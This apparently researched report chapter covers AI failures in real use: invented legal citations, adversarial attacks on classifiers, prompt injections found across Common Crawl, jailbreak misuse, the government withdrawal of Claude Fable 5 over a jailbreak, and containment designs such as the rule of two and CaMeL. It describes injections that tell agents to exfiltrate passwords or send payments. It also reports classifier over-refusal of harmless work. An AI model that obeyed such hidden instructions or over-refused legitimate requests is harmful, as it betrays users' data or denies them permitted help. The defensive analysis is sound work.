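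Hallucination rates could have a floor only at a given level of coverage, meaning the share of questions a model answers, because a developer can always reduce wrong answers by making the model decline more questions. The results fit an uneven decline, in which models' knowledge grows fairly reliably from one generation to the next but how often they abstain varies with each company's choices. A score from a single configuration reflects both knowledge and abstention, so it would be easier to tell whether the decline was slowing if developers reported error rates at several fixed levels of coverage.

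The results for jailbreaks and prompt injection are more consistent with attacks becoming harder than with either alternative. The hundredfold spread in FAR.AI's costs is hard to reconcile with a floor on failures set by the technology, because companies using similar technology at the same time would then get similar results. The spread suggests that most companies could do much better with known methods. Even so, the evidence that attacks are becoming steadily harder is thin. AISI's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours compares just two systems on one subject. In FAR.AI's tests, the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in xAI's Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four areas.

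The price also depends on the attacker's tools. Seven hours of an expert's time is a serious obstacle to someone who isn't an expert and can't hire one. If an AI system can do the same work unattended, the attacker only has to cover the cost of running it, which has been falling quickly. An attacker who wants a particular kind of help, and doesn't mind which model provides it, pays only the lowest price among the models, which was $24 for cyberattacks in FAR.AI's July test.

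## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Records from real use usually count only the failures that someone noticed and reported, while a controlled test also counts the attempts. Without the number of attempts, a thousand recorded failures could come from a tool that almost always works or from one that often fails.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the best records of hallucination, because opponents have a reason to look up every citation and judges publish their decisions. The most famous case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database, records that the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

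Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks hallucinations in legal filings. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. He doesn't try to count false citations that no court noticed.

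Vaquill AI, a legal data company, analysed the database in October, when 1,492 of its 2,184 entries came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, but these figures include both fines and opponents' legal fees. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been frank. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

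Opponents and courts lose time and money on these errors, but the client doesn't always lose the case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). But a New York lawyer's false citations led the judge to impose sanctions that ended the case, Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction used police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

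None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The number must be large. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. If lawyers routinely copied such errors into their filings and courts caught them, we would expect far more than 2,334 cases worldwide. Either lawyers correct most of the errors or courts miss many of them, and the database can't show which. Courts also rely on opponents to check citations, which works less well when both sides make the same mistake. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a case in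 which both sides' lawyers had used AI.

Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. The barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 British entries by October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones, and he warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some trackers include too much. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes one that listed a Nebraska case as an AI failure, although the lawyer denied using AI to write the passage and the court never determined where the false citations came from.

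Charlotin's quarterly case counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, but the latest counts are probably incomplete. His database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May, but his current figures imply that courts had decided about 1,630 by then, so he seems to have found well over a hundred of them later. Finding another 59 cases from the third quarter would erase the fall from the second. Models may also be making errors that are harder to notice. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on real decisions that a court had since set aside.

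### Attacks on image, malware and content classifiers

Adversarial examples have no comparable public record, and the best-known attacks on deployed classifiers are demonstrations by researchers. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab altered a road surface slightly and made a Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane. That year, the security firm Skylight Cyber got most of a large sample of malware past an antivirus program that relied on machine learning. In 2020, researchers at McAfee altered a speed-limit sign so that two older Teslas read 35 miles per hour as 85. These products were vulnerable, but we can't tell from the demonstrations whether criminals have used such attacks.

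Criminals alter images to get past classifiers, though often crudely. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements distorted to evade automatic filters, or about one in a thousand. This is a rare case in which we know how many items the researchers searched. The figure still isn't the attackers' success rate, because the sample doesn't include images that the filters had already removed.

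The distortions were obvious to people, so these images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. An advertiser has no reason to keep the change small as long as customers can still see what is being advertised. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers generally use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized the attacks studied in research.

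This probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory, where such attacks often succeed. Making a change too small to notice takes effort, which is worthwhile only if someone who noticed the change might intervene. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign instead of subtly altering it, and a malware author can write a new program or trick an employee into revealing a password.

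Poor detection may hide other cases. If altered malware fools a filter, the filter logs it as harmless. Investigators who find the malware later may not ask whether someone designed it to fool that filter, and a security company has little reason to publicise the answer. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence that adversarial examples haven't caused frequent, conspicuous disasters, but weak evidence about how often people use them to evade filters.

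### Prompt injection in products and on the web

Researchers regularly find prompt-injection flaws in commercial assistants. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. An earlier flaw, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and required no click from the victim (Capstone Technologies Group, *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. A confirmed flaw of this kind shows what an attacker could have done, but usually only the company that runs the product can check whether anyone did it.

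Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches in groups to validate them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight pages per million. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. Most of the others were in material from outsiders, such as job advertisements, and about 2% were in comments and similar posts.

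Two more search tools brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were apparently for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
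| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. Only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to extract confidential data, which is what people usually fear from prompt injection.

Khodayari and colleagues also took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injections in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models obeyed in 8% of trials when given only a page's plain text, while commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. A commercial model reading random pages from the archive would therefore obey an injection on about one page in 20 million.

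That figure is a poor guide to any particular user's risk, because an attacker can email a chosen victim instead of waiting for an agent to visit a website. It also comes from models that only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. But it helps to explain why attacks that succeed so often in tests seem to do little harm on the open web. The automated attacker that did so well against Claude Fable 5.1 had trained for the task and could keep trying. On the web, 54 templates account for 95% of injections, and attackers rarely see whether theirs worked.

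Google also scanned Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. Google's explanation is that injection used to be difficult and a hijacked assistant often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Malicious injections in its scans rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

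Later reports suggest that attackers are becoming more interested in money. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for the purpose. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba also used injection, sending agents prompts that sought data from users' computers as a measure against abuse, and that it has said it will stop.

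The web scans could be missing the most dangerous attacks. They cover little social media and no private email, and a website can show an injection to AI agents but hide it from an archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that used familiar phrases, mostly in English. Victims may not notice the attacks either, because 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. We know how many pages the scans searched, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many pages agents read, so we can't calculate how often injections succeed in real use.

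### Misuse with and without a jailbreak

Reports of AI misuse often don't distinguish jailbreaks from requests that the model would have granted anyway. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a clear case of jailbreaking, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic also found that hallucination hindered the attackers, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

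Other cases are harder to classify because the damage alone doesn't show whether the attacker had to get past a safeguard. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an operator who automated more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations. The beginner's vague prompts suggest that the models may simply have complied, since an attacker's requests can look the same as those of someone paid to test a company's security.

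Some misuse needs no jailbreak. In one of the English cases that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a tear-jerking statement that would achieve the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A chatbot's safeguards would not normally prevent it from writing an emotional statement.

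Better resistance to jailbreaks might have stopped the group that Anthropic described, but it would have made no difference to the police officer. To stop misuse that looks like ordinary work, a developer has to refuse more requests that are legitimate, check who its users are, or watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

Developers are the main source of information about jailbreaks in real use, because they can read the conversations. They choose which of the cases they detect to publish, usually without saying how many attempts failed or went unnoticed. They cannot see conversations with an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

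These gaps make it hard to compare the records with the AI Security Institute's tests, in which it found a universal jailbreak for every system. Jailbreaks may be rare in use because few people have both the skill to find one and a serious wish to do harm, and those who do can often use an open-weight model or disguise their work as legitimate instead. But a successful jailbreak has got past at least some of the safeguards, so the developer may learn of it only when a victim complains or a later investigation finds it. A short list of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

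## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier, after learning of a single jailbreak. Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use. The case is close to a test of a rule that permits no jailbreaks, although officials never announced such a rule and also gave other reasons for the restriction.

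### From release to relaunch

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. It released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says its own staff and outsiders, including the US government and the UK's AISI, had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

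Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, also tested Fable 5. Its researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

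Calls between Anthropic and senior officials followed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either version without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

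After two weeks of talks, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order on social media. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he could not see how the company could dismiss "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" as not serious.

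Other officials blamed the company's conduct. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," the official said. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another official, who told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

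Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion in their talks with the company.

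Jailbreaks and foreign access call for different remedies. Fixing a jailbreak in Fable 5 would not keep a foreign agency from obtaining Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. An order against foreign users does not stop an American criminal, who could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, with the jailbreak still unfixed, if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

According to Nolan, an official also said that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos. So the administration seems to have objected only to jailbreaks of models above some level of capability. That position is easier to defend than an objection to all jailbreaks, but the administration had not published the level.

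### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic is an interested party. It had just lost its best product and, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But some of its argument can be checked against other evidence.

On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Solid evidence supports this claim, since by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. When the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. This claim is broader, because it covers designs that nobody has built yet, and the theorems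 on jailbreaks support it only under conditions that may not hold.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

If that is right, the output that Amazon obtained was harmless compared with what anyone could already get. But this doesn't fully answer the officials, who may have been worried that the same technique would work on more dangerous requests. Testing it on such requests would show whether it does. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It adds that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that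 they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's opinion accurately, the department acted against a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a little generous. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of minor, known flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until 18 days later. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should refuse includes developing exploits, so the case for calling this exploit harmless depends on other models being able to write it too.

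### Katie Moussouris and the open letter

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (quoted in Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She says the researchers had asked for help finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs, which defenders need every day.

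Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic also thinks the problem cannot be eliminated, because it expects some attackers to get past any safeguard. Moussouris gives a different reason, which is that attackers and defenders want the same help, so even a system that understood every request perfectly could not always tell them apart. The forged approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied present the same difficulty, and in both cases the solution is evidence from outside the text, such as proof of who is asking.

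Whether Moussouris is right that this was no jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were for. Fable 5 refused the researchers at first, so they did get past a safeguard. But Anthropic said in a later post that finding flaws other tools can already find is low-risk, and that it blocks many such requests only as a precaution. So the researchers seem mostly to have got past the safeguards without getting the kind of help the safeguards exist to prevent. The exploit code is the exception, although Moussouris describes the researchers' scripts as tests of the repairs.

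More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number of signatories later passed 100. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes them as saying that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They pointed out that OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities, faced no restrictions.

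The letter is good evidence that people who defend computer systems wanted the model back. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the paper. It also contradicts Anthropic, which calls Mythos 5 more effective at this work than any other model. If the signatories are right, the restrictions had little point, but Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5 from the public also look weaker.

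Critics faulted both the government and Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions on such models may sometimes be warranted but said they need clear rules and a transparent process. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it targeted Anthropic in particular. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, though Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. An article reposted by MEXC describes observers who take Anthropic's warnings about its models seriously and therefore thought it may have been reckless to release Fable 5 with safeguards that might not be strong enough.

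### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to that technique and doesn't measure how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

The drawback is more refusals of harmless requests, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band a *safety margin*, and it means that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. A jailbreak that disguises a request slightly may then get into the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Fable 5 already had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

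A wider margin stops more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 in every million requests are dangerous. A classifier with a narrow margin might stop 95 of them along with 5,000 harmless requests, and one with a wide margin might stop 99 along with 50,000. Stopping four more dangerous requests would then mean refusing 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 for each. That might be worthwhile if the four could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if they concerned flaws that any scanner finds.

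In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledges more false alarms in routine coding and debugging but doesn't say how many more. A lawyer writing for Steptoe found that Fable 5, which had earlier balked at bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, seemed "even touchier than before". In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help will get a weaker model.

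When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. For the requests in Amazon's report, the classifier may therefore have changed little except which model answers. It could still improve security if it also catches similar requests for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic has given no figure for that.

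Like the classifier, Anthropic's data retention policy has drawbacks. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it says this harms its relations with customers.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

When Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious, they had no agreed way to measure severity. After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores.

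| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
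| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch.

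Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. A jailbreak that led to the same discovery today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This makes sense as a measure of the danger one jailbreak adds, but not of the total danger. Each time a developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises, and jailbreaks of everyone else's models receive lower severity scores. Open-weight models could raise the baseline permanently, since nobody can recall them. A regulator who relied on the scale alone might see scores fall while attacks became easier.

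The scale would probably not have settled the argument in June either. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. Officials who believed it unlocked a cyberweapon would have given it a high score for gain, and the draft has no rule for who decides when assessors disagree. The scale would at least have narrowed the dispute to whether weaker models could do the same work, a question that a few days of testing can answer.

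### What a ban on jailbreaks would require

Anthropic argued that a government policy of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. The company is almost certainly right about such a policy, because AISI's record shows that recent systems have failed even the easier standard of having no universal jailbreak.

The government did not hold to that standard. It let Fable 5 return with a classifier that blocks one technique most of the time, while Anthropic said openly that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. In the end, the government enforced something closer to a duty to repair known jailbreaks. Few of the old jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection still worked on Fable 5, which suggests that developers can largely meet such a duty. However, if every new classifier also refuses some harmless requests, these refusals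 may increase with each repair.

Unless it specified what a model must refuse, a ban would also favour developers who block less, because a jailbreak requires a safeguard to bypass. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 gave the same help as Fable 5 without any bypass, so their answers did not count as jailbreaks. Anthropic could have complied with a ban by allowing those requests too.

Developers would also have less reason to look for jailbreaks or report them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might share less with the government about possible vulnerabilities, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. The order also shut out some people who find jailbreaks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that limits on foreign access extend to other countries' AI safety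 institutes. These include AISI, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

### Licensing in practice

The order's legal basis is uncertain because the government published neither the order nor its reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it most likely rests on a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but never to restrict access for all foreigners. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says the export regulations do not easily fit the case. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

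Ten days before the order on Claude Fable 5, the president had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their models for testing before release. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion after the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

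The framework was still secret in October. That month *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a legal analysis on the website Lawfare, also described the result as a licensing system in practice. It lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The secrecy also makes it hard for developers to know how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. In June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be acceptable instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A company cannot test a model against that standard. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a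 transparent process based on technical facts.

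## Deployment designs that assume the failure will happen

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised developers to assume, when designing systems, that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, bases this advice on the lack of any built-in boundary between instructions and data in language models. He thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

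*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He doesn't say how much risk is too much, but he suggests estimating the worst case by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. In one of his examples, a system scores job applications, and hidden text in a CV gets the candidate an interview. If the same system could also read personnel files and send email, the worst case would be a leak of those files.

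His main recommendation is *containment*, or limiting what a model can do when it fails. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the limits, because an attacker can't override them there with a prompt. He endorses the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger isn't allowed to send email from the user's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

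### One malicious email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send Bob the budget report and says that Bob's new address is in the latest email. An attacker posing as Bob sent that email. It gives the attacker's address as Bob's and contains hidden instructions to search the inbox for passwords and send them to the same address.

An unprotected assistant puts the email in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. If it obeys the hidden instructions, the attacker gets the passwords. Even if it ignores them, the attacker gets the budget report, because the assistant has no reason to doubt the address. The email contains two attacks, the hidden instructions and the false address, and a design may stop only one of them.

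### Rules on combining an agent's powers

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make such an agent find private data and send it to the attacker. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

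Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can change things as well as send data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of three powers in any session. The powers are processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule allows three ways to handle the malicious email:

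- *No untrusted input.* The assistant reads only messages from senders it can verify, so the malicious email never reaches the model. It also can't read a genuine message from Bob's new address.
- *No private data.* The assistant works in a test mailbox with nothing worth stealing. The attacker gets nothing, but the assistant has no budget report to send.
- *No free communication.* The assistant can write only to trusted recipients, or to others once the user has approved the draft. The attacker's address isn't on the trusted list, so both attacks fail unless the user approves the message.

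Approval is a weak safeguard here. The user believes Bob has a new address, so a request to approve an unfamiliar address will look right. Phoning Bob would show whether the address is his. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and says the rule does not address less serious effects such as misinformation in an agent's answers.

Meta published no test results for the rule. The rule works by withholding a power from the agent, so its protection doesn't depend on a success rate, but developers have to remove that power completely. That is hard because any tool that can make a web request can carry data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one such command, and an attacker could use it to extract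 secrets. In all eleven attacks on real agents that the paper analyses, information flowed somewhere it should not have.

Companies usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route by which data leaves. Willison points out that this doesn't protect people who combine tools from different makers, since they may give one system all three capabilities without noticing.

### Code that decides what untrusted data can affect

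Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design in 2025 that lets an agent keep all three powers but controls how they interact. They called it CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal, the Dual LLM pattern. For the budget report, CaMeL would work like this:

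1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the report there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs the address, a *quarantined* model reads the email and returns one. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. Before it sends the report, it checks a policy, for example that reports may go only to trusted addresses.

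The hidden instructions have no effect, because the quarantined model can't search the inbox and the finished program contains no step that does. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the false address would send the report to the attacker, but in CaMeL the policy check stops the message or asks the user to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can therefore change the value of a variable but can't issue instructions to the planner. Code outside the model makes the control decisions, so Pant and colleagues' Inseparability Theorem does not apply.

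Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the checks switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations.

CaMeL's planner never sees the contents of an email, so it can't, for example, negotiate a meeting time. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets a little information through. Its quarantined model may pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer fixed in advance, but no free text. An attacker therefore can't use a score between 0 and 10 to pass on an order to search the inbox.

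For the malicious email, a designer could let the quarantined model choose the recipient only from the user's saved contacts. The attacker's address would not be on the list, so at worst the hidden instructions could make the assistant send the report to the wrong colleague. But if Bob really had a new address, the assistant couldn't use it.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this protection. The attacks were meant to steer a shopping agent away from a product, extract private entries from a calendar, and make a programming agent create an unauthorised file.

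| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

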